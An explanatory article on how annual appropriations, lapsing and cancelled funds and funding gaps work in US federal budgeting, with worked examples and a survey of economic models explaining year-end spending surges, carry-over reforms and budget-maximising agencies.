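# Annual appropriations, lapsing funds and year-end spending surges in public agencies

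## How annual appropriations work and what happens to unspent money

An annual appropriation is a law that lets a public agency commit money for a stated purpose, up to a stated amount, within a single fiscal year. When the year ends, the agency can no longer commit whatever is left. Most national governments use some version of this rule. As a result, agencies with leftover money tend to spend heavily in the final weeks of the year, which has worried officials for more than a century.

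The case for making unspent appropriations expire is that it limits an agency's power to spend money it does not need. Shareholders can press a company to pay out spare cash as dividends. An agency has no shareholders, so it keeps the power to spend its spare money unless the legislature takes that power back. Expiry does this automatically, on a date known in advance.

*Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) gives the standard account of the corporate problem. It defines free cash flow as the cash a firm has left after funding every project worth more than it costs, once future returns are discounted at the firm's cost of capital. Managers have reasons to keep that cash, since growth brings them power, higher pay and promotions to hand out. Paying it to shareholders shrinks the resources managers control and sends them back to the capital markets,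 under investors' scrutiny, the next time they want money. Jensen thought debt was a firmer promise to pay out cash than a dividend, because managers can later cut a dividend, while lenders can take a firm that misses its payments to bankruptcy court. His main example was the oil industry, where the ten largest companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion in 1984. The industry kept exploring at returns below its cost of capital, and Mobil bought a retailer and Exxon an office-equipment maker. In the studies Jensen collected, share prices mostly rose when firms took on debt to buy back stock, and mostly fell when they raised new cash by selling shares.

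Expiry resembles a dividend in one respect, because an agency whose authority ends on a fixed date has to return to its funder and justify its next budget. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, gives this as the reason for time limits in *Availability of Appropriations* (2004), a chapter of its manual on spending law. But owners have a motive to demand a dividend because they receive the money, whereas taxpayers receive nothing when an agency's authority expires, and hardly anyone has a personal stake in how much the agency leaves unused. Agencies also have no share price for investors to mark down on the day a bad purchase is announced, so an agency that buys badly in September faces at most an audit, months or years later. And since an agency loses only the money left at the deadline, it can avoid the loss by spending first.

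### One appropriation from enactment to cancellation

Congress passes and the president signs an appropriation act that gives an imaginary American agency $100 million for its running costs in fiscal year 2027. That year runs from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027. The agency now holds $100 million of budget authority, the legal power to commit public money. Under federal law, the money is available for one year unless the act expressly allows longer.

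An agency cannot use its whole annual appropriation at once. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, apportions the authority to spend it, usually by quarter or by project, so that the agency does not run out before the fiscal year ends. The agency then divides its share among its own offices. Under OMB's *Requirements for Reporting Antideficiency Act Violations* (2025), officials break the law when they exceed the amount in the account, the apportionment or the agency's own formal subdivision, whichever is lowest.

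During the year the agency incurs obligations, which are binding commitments to pay, by employing staff, placing orders, signing contracts and awarding grants. It settles them with payments, called outlays, when the bills fall due, sometimes years later. By the evening of 30 September 2027 the agency has obligated $99 million and paid $78 million of it. The $1 million it has not obligated expires at midnight, and after that the agency cannot use it for new commitments.

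The account stays open for five more fiscal years, but only so that the agency can pay what it still owes and correct its recorded obligations up or down. If a contractor finishes $1 million under price, the agency deobligates that sum (cancels that part of the obligation) but cannot buy anything new with it. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2004) describes a 1983 case in which a contractor making thermal viewers for the Army came in under price and proposed to supply extra viewers with the difference. GAO agreed with the Army that any extra viewers had to be paid for with current funds, although the need for them dated from the original year.

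If another contract costs $0.8 million more than the agency recorded, the agency can cover the difference with expired money, because it made the commitment in the year the money was for. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Expiration and Cancellation of Unobligated Funds* (2024), the head of the agency or a designated officer must approve contract changes that add more than $4 million. For changes that add more than $25 million, the agency must also notify congressional committees and wait 30 days.

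On 30 September 2032 the account closes, and the law cancels any balance left in it. In the example, this includes $0.4 million for a bill that has not yet arrived. When the bill comes, the agency pays it from its current appropriation, but total payments on such old bills may not exceed 1 per cent of that appropriation or the cancelled balance, whichever is smaller. Congress adopted this procedure in 1990, after agencies had spent years building up large old balances that were no longer tied to a particular year.

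| Millions of dollars | Paid | Owed but not yet paid | Not committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026, start of the year | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 30 September 2027, expiry | 78 | 21 | 1 |
| 30 September 2032, just before closing | 98.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| After cancellation | 98.4 | 0 | 0 |

The $1.6 million that is lost in the last row matches the real average. GAO's *A Few Agencies and Program-Specific Factors Explain Most Unused Funds* (2021) put cancelled balances at 1.6 per cent of all time-limited budget authority between 2009 and 2019, or $23.9 billion a year. The rate never exceeded 2.5 per cent. In the accounts that GAO examined closely, most of the money was left over for ordinary reasons. The Army had planned for more troops than it deployed, contracts cost less than estimated, and some states turned down money for a programme to prevent teenage pregnancy, which the department had no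 authority to use for anything else. The low rate does not show whether agencies need nearly all of the money they get, because it could result from either accurate budgeting or a rush to commit everything before the deadline.

An appropriation gives an agency permission to incur bills, which the government pays as they fall due, out of taxes and borrowing. Expiry ends the agency's permission to add new bills. People often describe the final step, cancellation, as unspent money "returning to the Treasury". GAO uses the phrase too, but explains in a footnote to the manual that for the most part the money never left. Cancelling $1.6 million therefore moves no cash, and the government borrows $1.6 million less than it would have if the agency had spent the full amount.

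An agency with an annual appropriation has no cash balance to hoard, and its spending authority expires on a known date. To keep resources past that date, it has to convert the authority into something else, such as goods in a warehouse, a building or a signed contract.

### Purpose, amount and time

Every appropriation limits what an agency may spend money on, how much it may spend and when. Officials may spend the money only on the purposes Congress named and on what those purposes reasonably require, so the department in GAO's example could not move the money that states had declined. They may not spend more than the amount appropriated. Congress varies the time limit most. The default is one year, but military construction typically gets five. The Constitution limits army appropriations to two years, while some accounts hold no-year money, which stays available until the agency spends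 it.

The bona fide needs rule allows an agency to charge an annual appropriation only for a genuine need of that year. This prevents agencies from getting around the time limit by buying next year's supplies with this year's money. GAO's manual gives the example of an office that breaks the rule by buying another truckload of pencils in September when it already has several years' worth in stock.

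In 1921, when the fiscal year ended on 30 June, a federal office ordered petrol three days before year-end, for monthly delivery during the following year. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, refused to let the office pay for it with the old year's money. A typewriter bought in late June might meet a need the office had discovered in spring. But an office uses up petrol as it goes, and it could not receive any of this petrol before July.

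An order's date alone does not show whether the spending was proper. In 1901 the Comptroller of the Treasury, who then decided such questions, ruled that an appropriation is as available on the last day of the year as on any other. A different rule would penalize careful offices that keep a reserve for emergencies.

GAO's *Architect of the Capitol* (2026), issued in April, shows how much room this leaves. On 27 September 2023, again three days before the end of the fiscal year, the office in charge of the Capitol buildings signed a $4.56 million order for 115,000 COVID-19 tests and 100,000 each of two kinds of mask, boxes of gloves and containers of disinfectant wipes. All of it arrived in the next fiscal year. The office's inspector general doubted that staff would use such quantities before they expired. By August 2024 the office had handed out 30,780 tests, 580 boxes of gloves and none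 of the N95 masks. GAO still upheld the purchase, accepting that an emergency stock can be a need of the year in which the agency orders it, as long as the quantity and delivery time are reasonable. It added that the need remains valid even if supplies expire unused.

Two offices ordered supplies three days before a deadline, for delivery after it, and got opposite answers because their reasons for buying differed. GAO's reasoning is sensible for emergency stocks, which are meant to be stored until needed. But it also gives an agency with a plausible plan on file a good deal of latitude in late September, and outsiders will find it hard to tell prudent buying from stockpiling.

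Congress has loosened the rule further by statute. Most agencies may sign a twelve-month contract for a continuing service, such as window cleaning, late in the year and charge all of it to the expiring appropriation. Under certain conditions, they may also contract for the goods or services they need for up to five years. Without such a statute, the year charged depends on whether half the work would be worth having. An agency charges window cleaning to the year in which it is done, because having half the windows clean is still useful. It charges a whole study to the year in which it signs the contract, because half a study is nearly worthless.

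The commitment must also be specific. Two weeks before the deadline for using fiscal 2004 money, the Defense Department tried to use it up by ordering "equipment" from an internal store. GAO held in a 2007 decision, which it cites in the Capitol case, that this order did not obligate any money, but that a separate order for a named model of printer did.

### Spending too much and spending too little

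Two statutes enforce these limits, one against overspending and one against deliberate underspending. The first is the Antideficiency Act, an informal name for a group of provisions. GAO's summary page *Antideficiency Act* explains that federal employees may not commit or spend more than an appropriation holds, or commit the government to spending before an appropriation exists. With some exceptions, they also may not accept unpaid work, because an agency could otherwise create a moral obligation to pay the workers and leave Congress to meet it. An agency that breaks these rules must report the violation to the president and Congress and send a copy to GAO, which compiles the reports in volumes such as *Fiscal Year 2025 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2026). According to *Antideficiency Act Background*, an archived GAO page, the Act is the only fiscal statute in its title of the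 federal code that provides for both administrative and criminal sanctions.

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits the president's power to withhold money that Congress has appropriated. Congress passed it after President Nixon refused to spend appropriated funds. A president who wants to cancel funds must send Congress a request, and may hold the money back for up to 45 days while Congress considers it. If Congress does not pass a bill approving the cancellation in that time, the president must release the money. An agency can still lawfully leave a balance when a programme costs less than expected, because the Act is aimed at officials who withhold money to avoid carrying out what Congress funded.

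The procedure worked as Congress designed it with the Rescissions Act of 2025, which cancelled funds at President Trump's request. This was the first success of its kind since 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025). But a president can get around the procedure by sending the request fewer than 45 days before the end of the fiscal year, because the money can then expire while Congress is still considering it. This is known as a pocket rescission.

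President Trump used a pocket rescission in August 2025 to block $4.9 billion of foreign aid, the first in nearly 50 years (Freking, 2026, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending approved by Congress*, Associated Press). OMB held the money back through apportionment, the step that normally paces an agency's spending. A second pocket rescission, on 25 September 2026, covered about $810 million, mostly for domestic programmes. Five days remained in the fiscal year, and the House of Representatives was away until after the elections.

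The White House argues that the Act permits the manoeuvre because it does not expressly prohibit it. GAO disagrees, and Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) quotes its central point, that the president "may not force the expiration of budget authority Congress has already enacted". GAO has the stronger textual argument, since the Act requires the president to release the funds unless Congress finishes a bill cancelling them. The courts have not finally decided. In 2025 the Supreme Court let the foreign aid cancellation go ahead, in a brief order that it said was not a final ruling on the merits. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, a critical think-tank account from October 2026, adds that no court has yet ruled for the administration on the merits. By then, states and others had sued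 over the second cancellation.

Whatever the courts decide, the dispute shows a weakness in using expiry dates as a legislative control. The legislature sets the deadline, but someone else releases the money and can block programmes the legislature wanted by withholding the money until it expires.

### Two things called a lapse

Budget writers use "lapse" for two events, and in the United States both can happen at midnight on 30 September. One is the expiry of unspent balances, as with the $1 million in the example. The other is a funding gap, which occurs when an appropriation ends before Congress has passed a new one. A funding gap stops even an agency that committed all its money by the deadline and so had no balance left to expire.

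A funding gap leads to a shutdown because, under the Antideficiency Act, almost any new commitment, including another day's wages, is unlawful without an appropriation in force. According to the Congressional Research Service, many appropriations ended in October 2025 with no successor, and agencies generally had to stop work. During a shutdown, officials may continue work that protects life or property, and offices with unexpired money from earlier years can keep using it.

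When funds expire, an agency typically loses a percent or two of a budget it has already been able to use. A funding gap has a much larger effect, suspending nearly everything the agency does until the legislature agrees on funding.

### Spending outside the annual vote, and other countries

Annual appropriations control only about a quarter of federal spending in the United States. Permanent laws fund Social Security pensions, most of Medicare and interest on the debt, so these payments continue whether or not Congress passes a budget that year. For food assistance to poor households, a standing law sets who qualifies, but Congress still appropriates the money annually. Some agencies are also funded partly by fees or by revolving funds, which they refill by charging customers. The expiry of unspent money most affects the armed forces and the running costs of ordinary departments.

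Britain also appropriates money one year at a time. Its fiscal year ends on 31 March, and Parliament votes in advance to fund the first months of the next one, so departments seldom face a gap in funding. British departments draw cash from the government's central account and owe back whatever they have drawn but not used, so it is more accurate to describe them as returning money.

Germany's federal budget is annual too, although officials may carry some unspent money forward, notably for investment. When a new budget is late, Article 111 of the constitution lets the government keep paying for existing institutions, legal obligations and building projects already under way until parliament passes it. Ministries can therefore lose unspent money at the end of one year without risking closure at the start of the next.

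## Formal models of spending before a deadline

An agency that would lose its unspent money on 30 September could avoid the loss by spending evenly all year, so expiry alone cannot explain a September rush. The economist Stuart Baumann makes this point in *Putting it off for later*, a short research summary. An explanation must show why agencies hold money back early in the year and why they spend it before the year ends. Economists disagree about both, and each account implies a different remedy.

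### Saving for emergencies

Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, explain the surge by uncertainty. They divide the fiscal year into two halves and give an agency a fixed budget, B, to cover both. In each half the agency learns α, which measures how much good its spending can do at that time, and then decides how much to commit, x. An influenza outbreak, a change in military strategy or a fall in building costs can raise α. The value of what the agency buys is α·v(x), where v rises with spending but with diminishing returns. Returns diminish because a contracting office with a fixed staff has less time for each contract when it signs many at once, and because an agency that ranks its projects pays for the best ones first.

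When the agency chooses its first-half spending, it knows α₁ but only the odds for α₂. It picks the amounts that maximize

α₁·v(x₁) + E[α₂·v(x₂)], subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ B,

where E stands for the expected value. The agency loses anything it has not committed by the end of the second half. The legislature values the agency's purchases exactly as the agency does, but it also counts the cost of public money, λ for each unit spent. So the agency in this model has no wish for luxuries and does not shirk. It differs from the legislature only in that leftover money is worth nothing to it.

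Suppose the budget is 100, v(x) is the natural logarithm of x, and α is equally likely to be 1 or 3 in each half of the year. The agency equates the value of one more unit now, α₁/x₁, with the expected value of one more unit later, 2/x₂, so first-half spending is x₁ = 100·α₁/(α₁ + 2). It spends 33.3 if the early need is low and 60 if it is high, an average of 46.7. In the second half it spends the rest, an average of 53.3. The table shows the four equally likely years and how much spending is wasteful if public money costs 0.02 per unit.

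| α in first half | α in second half | Spent in first half | Spent in second half | Value of the last unit spent | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 0.015 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 60 | 40 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 60 | 40 | 0.075 | 0 |

If α were always 2, the agency would spend 50 in each half. Uncertainty shifts spending towards the end because the agency cuts first-half spending by 16.7 when early need is low but adds only 10 when it is high. The increase is smaller because each extra unit spent early leaves the second half shorter of money. Liebman and Mahoney prove that a late surge occurs whenever first-half spending rises with α₁ at a decreasing rate, as it does for the logarithm and several other standard value functions.

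They also prove that money spent late buys less value per unit spent. In the example, the agency gets almost the same value on average in both halves but spends 14 per cent more in the second.

Liebman and Mahoney call spending wasteful when the last unit is worth less to the agency than the cost of public money, which is 0.02 here. When needs are low (α = 1), an extra unit is worth 1/x, which falls below 0.02 once spending passes 50. An agency that enters the second half with 66.7 and then finds that needs are low still spends all of it, because each unit has some value and unspent money will lapse. The 16.7 it spends beyond 50 is wasteful.

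Such waste can occur even when the agency's budget is too small. In the example, the agency wastes money in one year out of four, yet a legislature that weighed the expected value of the agency's work against a cost of 0.02 would give it 200, twice what it has. At 200 the agency would waste more, up to 83.3 in the second half alone, but the legislature would still be right to fund it at that level if expiry were the only rule available.

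A late rush of lower-quality purchases can also arise without waste. An agency might have a fixed list of projects, start with the best, and do a large number of minor but worthwhile ones at the end of the year. Spending would then rise and quality fall, as in Liebman and Mahoney's model. They distinguish the two explanations by testing their other implications. An agency working through a fixed list would not change its timing if it could carry money over, yet the Justice Department, which may carry over money for information technology, shows little late rush in that category. Saving for emergencies should also make year-end spending erratic, since some years leave an agency with a large reserve and others with almost none. In the American procurement data, agencies' shares of spending in the last week varied about 50 per cent more than in other weeks.

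### Carry-over and the commitment problem

If expiry causes the waste, the natural remedy is to let agencies keep what they save. Liebman and Mahoney study this remedy by extending the model to an endless series of twelve-month years. Its effect depends on how the legislature treats the savings when it sets the next budget.

Suppose the budget follows the calendar year and the legislature has decided that the agency should start each year with 100. In December the agency saves 16.7 instead of spending it on things of little value. In January the legislature sees the 16.7 and appropriates only 83.3. The agency starts the year with 100, as it would have if it had spent the money, so it gains nothing by giving up the December purchases. An agency that expects this will spend all its money by the end of the year, even if it is allowed to carry money over.

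This is a commitment problem. The legislature would gain by promising not to take agencies' savings, but once an agency has saved, the legislature does better by breaking the promise. It need not be hostile or short-sighted to do so, since in the model it is setting the right budget for the year.

A legislature that can bind itself should appropriate the same amount every year regardless of how much the agency has saved. The surge and the fall in quality then disappear. The outcome still falls short of the ideal because the agency can save for future years but cannot borrow from them. Liebman and Mahoney also reject letting agencies keep only half of their savings, because an agency would then still have a reason to buy some things that are worth less than they cost.

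To estimate the gain, they chose two parameters, one for how quickly returns diminish and one for how much needs vary from month to month, so that simulated agencies produced the surge and the drop in quality seen in federal data. In this model, a legislature that allowed full carry-over and kept its promise could cut the agency's budget by 13 per cent and get the same value. If agencies could also borrow from future budgets, the gain would be about 19 per cent. The 19 per cent figure is an upper bound because agencies can already ask Congress for extra money in an emergency.

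Much weaker reforms capture most of the benefit:

| Reform | Share of the gain from full carry-over |
|---|---|
| One month's grace to use old money | 41% |
| Two months' grace | 66% |
| Four months' grace | 90% |
| Two-year budgets | 70% |
| Three-year budgets | 90% |

In the model, a grace period lets the agency spend its old money at a sensible pace, because the new year's appropriation has already arrived and can serve as the emergency reserve. The grace period therefore does more than move the rush from September to January.

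The promise does not have to be fully reliable either. If the legislature has only a 25 per cent chance of leaving savings alone, the model still yields more than half the gain, because a one-in-four chance of keeping the money is worth more than a nearly worthless purchase. Liebman and Mahoney suggest making the promise easier to keep by leaving savings out of the standard budget tables. Reputation may also help, because an agency that loses its savings once may never save again, and other agencies will notice. Congress's habit of finishing budgets late helps too, because a grace period of a few months has often ended by the time Congress settles the new appropriation, leaving no balance to deduct.

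The 13 per cent estimate assumes the model is true, and two parts of it deserve caution. The evidence on quality comes from ratings of large information technology projects, which are a small part of what agencies buy. The model also assumes there is no unofficial carry-over. If agencies already store value by buying goods they will need anyway, or by "parking" money in contracts they can put to another use later, legal carry-over would add less. Liebman and Mahoney find little year-end buying of easily stored goods such as fuel, but stockpiling such goods is only one way to carry value over unofficially. They also warn that unless savings stay with the office that made them, each office still has a reason to spend everything in its own account.

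### Procrastination and uncertain prices

In *Putting It Off for Later*, Baumann (2019) proposes that officials hold money back because committing it takes effort, which they prefer to put off. Managers judge them partly by how much of the budget they have used by the end of the fiscal year, so they do the work as that date approaches. This can produce a surge even when needs are certain.

*Putting it off for later* uses British data to argue against emergency saving as the explanation for year-end surges. Although departments have been able to carry money over since 1998, under rules that later became tighter, their capital spending in the final month has exceeded the monthly average in every year since. Among Northern Ireland's departments between 2008 and 2013, those with the least uncertainty had the largest surges, but if departments were saving for emergencies, those with the most uncertainty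 should have had the largest. Emergency saving could explain the sums departments hold back only if demand for their services were many times less predictable than inflation, unemployment or interest rates.

The persistence of the British surge is the weakest of these points, because Liebman and Mahoney's model predicts the same result if departments expect the Treasury to deduct their savings. The Northern Irish comparison is harder to answer, although it comes from one small government and depends on how uncertainty is measured. The implausible size of the shocks also matters for the 13 per cent estimate. Liebman and Mahoney inferred how unpredictable agencies' needs are from the surge and the drop in quality, rather than measuring it directly. This would overstate the role of uncertainty if part of the surge comes from delay.

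Carry-over does little to help an agency that procrastinates, and may make matters worse by removing the deadline. Liebman and Mahoney concede that a year-end deadline may push agencies to proceed with projects that would otherwise languish. Baumann instead proposes a charge on spending, at a rate that rises during the year. For example, if the charge is zero for the first six months and 20 per cent for the last six, a department with £120 can buy £120 worth of goods early in the year but only £100 worth later, with the other £20 going back to the treasury. In a model fitted to Northern Irish spending, such charges raised the value of public spending by more than 10 per cent in every variation tried. A drawback is that a department with a genuine emergency late in the year would also pay the charge.

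Uncertainty about prices can also produce a late surge. Klymak and Baumann (2022), in *Paying over the odds at the end of the fiscal year*, model a department that can either invite competing bids or negotiate with one supplier. Competition is cheaper on average but less predictable. Suppose a tender for some equipment will cost either 100 or 60, with equal chance, while a negotiated contract costs 88 for certain. Early in the year the department prefers the tender because it costs 80 on average. Near the deadline, with 90 left, it prefers to negotiate and pay 88. If the tender came in at 100, the department could not afford the equipment, and if it came in at 60, the department would have 30 left that would soon expire.

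In this account, the department wastes money by overpaying for things it needs, so a check on whether purchases were necessary would miss the waste. Another remedy, under this account, is to limit negotiated contracts near the end of the year. Researchers can also observe prices, whereas shocks to an agency's needs are mostly hidden.

Hurley, Brimberg and Fisher (2014) also treat costs as uncertain in *Use it or lose it*, which models a defence department's operating budget. They conclude that rewarding managers for spending all their authorized funds is inefficient. Siemroth (2023) summarizes the reasoning in *Ending Wasteful Year-End Spending*: a planner who wants the most value from the money but does not know what will come up spends cautiously and often finishes with some left. In that setting, an unspent balance can be a sign of good management, and a rule against having one lowers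 the value of what the department buys.

All these accounts concern purchases that can wait. Many front-line officials instead decide one case at a time and have no large order to place in September. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) models such decisions under a fiscal-year budget. In the model, once there is ample money for the cases ahead, an official's willingness to spend no longer depends on how much is left. Records from 1,329 days between fiscal years 2009 and 2013 are consistent with the model. They contain no evidence that the link between unspent money and officials' overrides of predicted placements grew stronger as the year went on. A surge may therefore depend on the kind of work an agency does as well as on its budget rule.

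### When expiry makes officials work harder

In the models above, a last-minute spending spree is only a loss. Khalil, Kim and Lawarree (2019) argue in *Use It or Lose It* that the prospect of a spree can be useful, because some officials will work hard to avoid one.

In the model, the legislature cannot observe what an agency produces, so it gives the agency a fixed budget. An official produces an amount X at a cost of c·X²/2, where c turns out to be low or high. The official can raise q, the probability of low costs, by planning well and looking for savings. This effort has a disutility of q²/2ψ, so a larger ψ means that effort comes more easily. The agency spends any money not used for output on things outside its mission, such as conferences in attractive locations.

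The official values each unit of that outside spending at k, a number between 0 and 1. An environmentalist running an environmental agency would have a k near 0. Khalil and colleagues cite Alabama as an example of a k near 1, because the law there until recently let sheriffs keep unspent money budgeted for prisoners' meals. One sheriff used it to buy a beach house for $740,000.

One of their numerical examples sets c at 0.1 or 1, k at 0.5 and the budget at 2 a year. With low costs, the official spends the whole budget on the mission and produces 6.3 units. With high costs, the official produces only 0.67 units, which cost 0.22, and spends the other 1.78 on a spree. The official's own payoff is 4.3 with low costs and 1.3 with high costs, and this difference of 3 is the reason to make an effort.

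Carry-over changes the incentive to make an effort in two opposing ways. Effort becomes more useful if it improves the odds in both years, but high costs now matter less to an official who can save the money and try again next year.

The trade-off is easiest to see in the simplest version of the model, where the agency produces only once. Let G be the gap between the official's good and bad payoffs. The official chooses q = ψG under expiry and q = 2ψG/(1 + 2ψG) under carry-over, so expiry induces more effort whenever ψG exceeds one half. But carry-over gives the agency a second chance at low costs, so the legislature prefers expiry only when ψG exceeds √3/2, or about 0.87.

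Khalil and colleagues find expiry best when the gap is wide. Motivated, well-matched officials get little pleasure from a spree, so the bad outcome is worse for them and the gap is wider. Strict supervision has the same effect because it makes perks harder to enjoy. A larger budget also widens the gap, up to a point, because there is more to gain from low costs when there is enough money to exploit them.

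Since q under expiry equals ψG, the threshold implies that the legislature in the simple model prefers expiry only if the official achieves low costs at least 87 per cent of the time. With a budget of the size the legislature would choose, a spree then happens in at most about one year in eight, so the argument does not apply to an agency that has one every September.

The advantage of expiry can also be very small. In the example above, extended so that the agency produces in both years, the probability of low costs is 98.7 per cent under expiry and 98.6 per cent under carry-over. Expiry raises the legislature's total payoff of about 8.5 by 0.011, or roughly a tenth of one per cent. Khalil and colleagues have shown that expiry can be the better rule, a possibility many critics of year-end spending had overlooked, but the example gives no reason to expect a large benefit.

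They also suggest combining expiry with a bonus for returning money. An official will return money if the bonus per unit is at least k, so the most motivated officials would need the smallest bonus. The Alabama sheriffs show the danger of letting officials profit from money they do not spend.

### Private misuse, audits and partial carry-over

In Siemroth's model, the official learns privately each year how much the agency needs. Spending up to that amount is worth 1 per unit to both the official and the legislature. Spending beyond it, such as on the $9,000 chair that the Pentagon bought at one year-end, is worth something to the official but nothing to the legislature. If unspent money expires, the official meets the agency's needs and misuses the rest.

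Full carry-over reduces misuse but does not end it. Suppose the agency receives 100 a year, its needs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 200, and misused money is worth 0.2 per unit to the official. In a year with no needs, the official saves 60 and misuses 40. The agency then has 160 available next year, and there is a 20 per cent chance that needs will exceed that amount, so one more saved unit is worth 0.2 to the official, the same as a misused one.

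If the legislature takes a fifth of whatever the official saves, the official puts aside 62.5, of which 50 carries over into the next year, and misuses only 37.5. The levy makes each saved unit less useful, but it also tightens next year's budget, which gives the official a reason to save more. In this example the second effect is stronger. Siemroth compares this to retirement saving, where people may put more aside when returns fall.

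Limiting carry-over reduces misuse by 2.5 but leaves the agency with 10 less to meet real needs the next year. This is worthwhile only when public money is expensive, misuse is worth fairly little to the official, and the budget is neither so large that saving is pointless nor so small that the official would save everything anyway. Otherwise, full carry-over is best.

This result contradicts Liebman and Mahoney's finding that a legislature should never take a share of savings. Their model assumes that the agency wants what the legislature wants, so a levy on savings only distorts good decisions, whereas here the official would misuse part of the money and a levy can make the official more careful with it. Total expiry is no better than reliably promised carry-over in either model.

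Carry-over also changes which spending the legislature should audit. In Siemroth's model, an audit is costly but reveals the agency's true needs, and the penalty for misuse is large enough to deter it. When money expires, the legislature should audit all spending above some threshold, and an official with few needs then spends up to that threshold. When carry-over works, the best rule can be to audit a middle range of spending but not the highest. An official with spare money would prefer to save some of it, so one who spends the entire budget must have needed it.

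Low budgets can substitute for audits. If auditing is expensive and public money is scarce, the legislature may do best to give the agency less than it could need in a bad year, accepting some unmet needs in return for less misuse.

Siemroth also describes a 2019 model by Malenko without annual budgets. In this model, officials like to overspend, and the best arrangement gives them a small, capped account that refills over time and never expires. They pay for minor projects from the account, while the central office audits each large project and then pays for it directly. The cap and the individual approvals limit the resources that officials control without needing a deadline, but this arrangement requires far more attention from the central office than a legislature normally gives to one agency.

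### The ratchet effect

An agency may also spend its whole budget to protect next year's, even when it has no use for the money. This incentive is called the ratchet effect.

Suppose an agency needs 80 a year and receives 100, but the legislature does not know whether it needs 80 or 100. If the agency leaves 20 unspent, the legislature learns that it needs only 80 and sets every later budget at 80. If the agency values each year's money at 95 per cent of the previous year's, a permanent loss of 20 a year costs it 380 in present terms. The agency can prevent that loss by spending the 20 on something useless. Liebman and Mahoney note that the incentive is even stronger when the legislature treats this year's spending as the baseline for the next.

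The ratchet effect also makes it harder for the legislature to learn how much agencies need. If agencies that need 80 and agencies that need 100 all spend 100, the legislature cannot use their spending to tell them apart.

The commitment problem can occur without a ratchet effect. It arises when a legislature deducts an agency's savings once, without having learned anything new about the agency. A ratchet effect occurs when the legislature concludes from the savings that the agency will need less money in future years too. Protecting agencies' balances would solve only the commitment problem, because an agency could keep the 20 it had saved and still face a budget of 80 from then on.

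Neither Liebman and Mahoney nor Siemroth models a ratchet formally. In both models, the legislature already knows the average and variability of the agency's needs, so it learns nothing about later needs from low spending in the first half. A ratchet can arise only if the agency knows something lasting about its own needs that the legislature does not, which is surely common in practice.

Some pressure to spend comes from politicians. Siemroth observes that American politicians appear to regard unspent money as a sign that an agency is not doing its job. This view can be rational for them because unspent money is cancelled only after five years, which is longer than a four-year term, and only spending can help their constituents sooner.

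The ratchet effect explains why agencies use up their budgets by the end of the year, but not why they wait until September to do it. An agency afraid of a budget cut could spend its full budget evenly from October onwards. The late rush needs another cause, such as procrastination or saving money for emergencies.

### What the agency wants in each model

The models recommend different rules largely because they start from different assumptions about the agency's aims.

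| Model | What the agency or official wants | Preferred rule |
|---|---|---|
| Liebman and Mahoney | The same results as the legislature, ignoring the cost of money | Full carry-over, with a promise to leave savings alone |
| Baumann | To put off the effort of spending, and to have used the budget by year-end | A charge on spending that rises during the year |
| Klymak and Baumann | To buy what it needs without running short or losing money | Limits on negotiated contracts late in the year |
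| Khalil and colleagues | Mission results, plus some pleasure from perks | Expiry, if the official is motivated or the budget large |
| Siemroth | To meet real needs first, then private benefits | Full or partial carry-over, with selective audits |

Several of these models predict a year-end surge, so observing one does not show which model is right. Researchers have to test predictions on which the models differ, such as whether surges are larger in departments with unpredictable needs or whether prices rise near the deadline. More than one model may also fit the same agency, since a department can keep a sensible reserve and then be slow to use it.

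Even the least trustworthy official in the table puts the agency's real needs ahead of private benefits. Siemroth acknowledges that some officials would put private benefits first, but sets those cases aside. The models also give the agency no way to campaign for a larger annual budget. An agency that shapes its own appropriation, as in William Niskanen's theory of budget-seeking officials, could respond to expiring funds by asking for more each year.

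The models measure the losses from expiry better than its benefits. Liebman and Mahoney mention that annual budgets may give Congress more control over the executive, but they leave this benefit out of their calculation. The agency in their model shares the legislature's goals, so it would build up a prudent reserve and use it well if its money never expired. The 13 per cent is therefore the loss from expiry for an agency that could safely keep its savings. Expiry might be worth that loss for an agency that would use a growing reserve to escape the legislature's control, but these models do not estimate the value of keeping that control.

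## Theories of agencies that seek larger budgets

The expiry of unspent funds in September does not limit how much an agency requests in its next budget. The economist William Niskanen (1968) set out the best-known theory of an agency that always wants a larger budget in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, and expanded it into a book in 1971. An official may care about salary, perks, reputation, power, patronage or ease of managing the agency, and Niskanen contended that all of these grow with the agency's total budget. He thought the theory also fitted officials who mainly want to do good, and remarked that the most distinguished public servants of recent years had substantially increased their agencies' budgets.

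### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

In Niskanen's model, the agency is the only supplier of its service and the only party that knows what the service costs. The legislature votes a single sum for a year's activity rather than buying inspections or battalions one at a time. The agency can therefore propose a quantity and a budget together, and the legislature must accept both or go without the service.

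Suppose that Q food inspections a year are worth 100Q − Q² to the legislature and cost the agency at least 20Q + Q². Each extra inspection is worth a little less than the one before and costs a little more. At 20 inspections, one more would be worth 60 and cost 60, so 20 is the efficient number. Those 20 are worth 1,600 and cost 800, leaving a surplus of 800. A legislature that knew the costs would order 20 and pay 800.

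The agency instead offers 40 inspections for 2,400, which is both what they cost to carry out and what they are worth to the legislature. The legislature is therefore no worse off than with no inspections at all. The second 20 inspections cost 800 more than they are worth, which cancels the whole surplus from the first 20.

The legislature made a mistake in approving 2,400, but an auditor would find nothing wrong with this agency, because it carries out every inspection as cheaply as possible. It also has no money left at the end of the year, so the expiry of funds has no effect on it.

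The agency does receive more than it needs when its costs are low. If each inspection costs a flat 20, the legislature would pay at most 2,500 for any number of inspections. It would pay that much for 50, which cost only 1,000. Niskanen expected an agency in this position to raise its costs to use up the other 1,500, so it too would have nothing left to expire. The ratchet effect gives it a further reason not to return the money.

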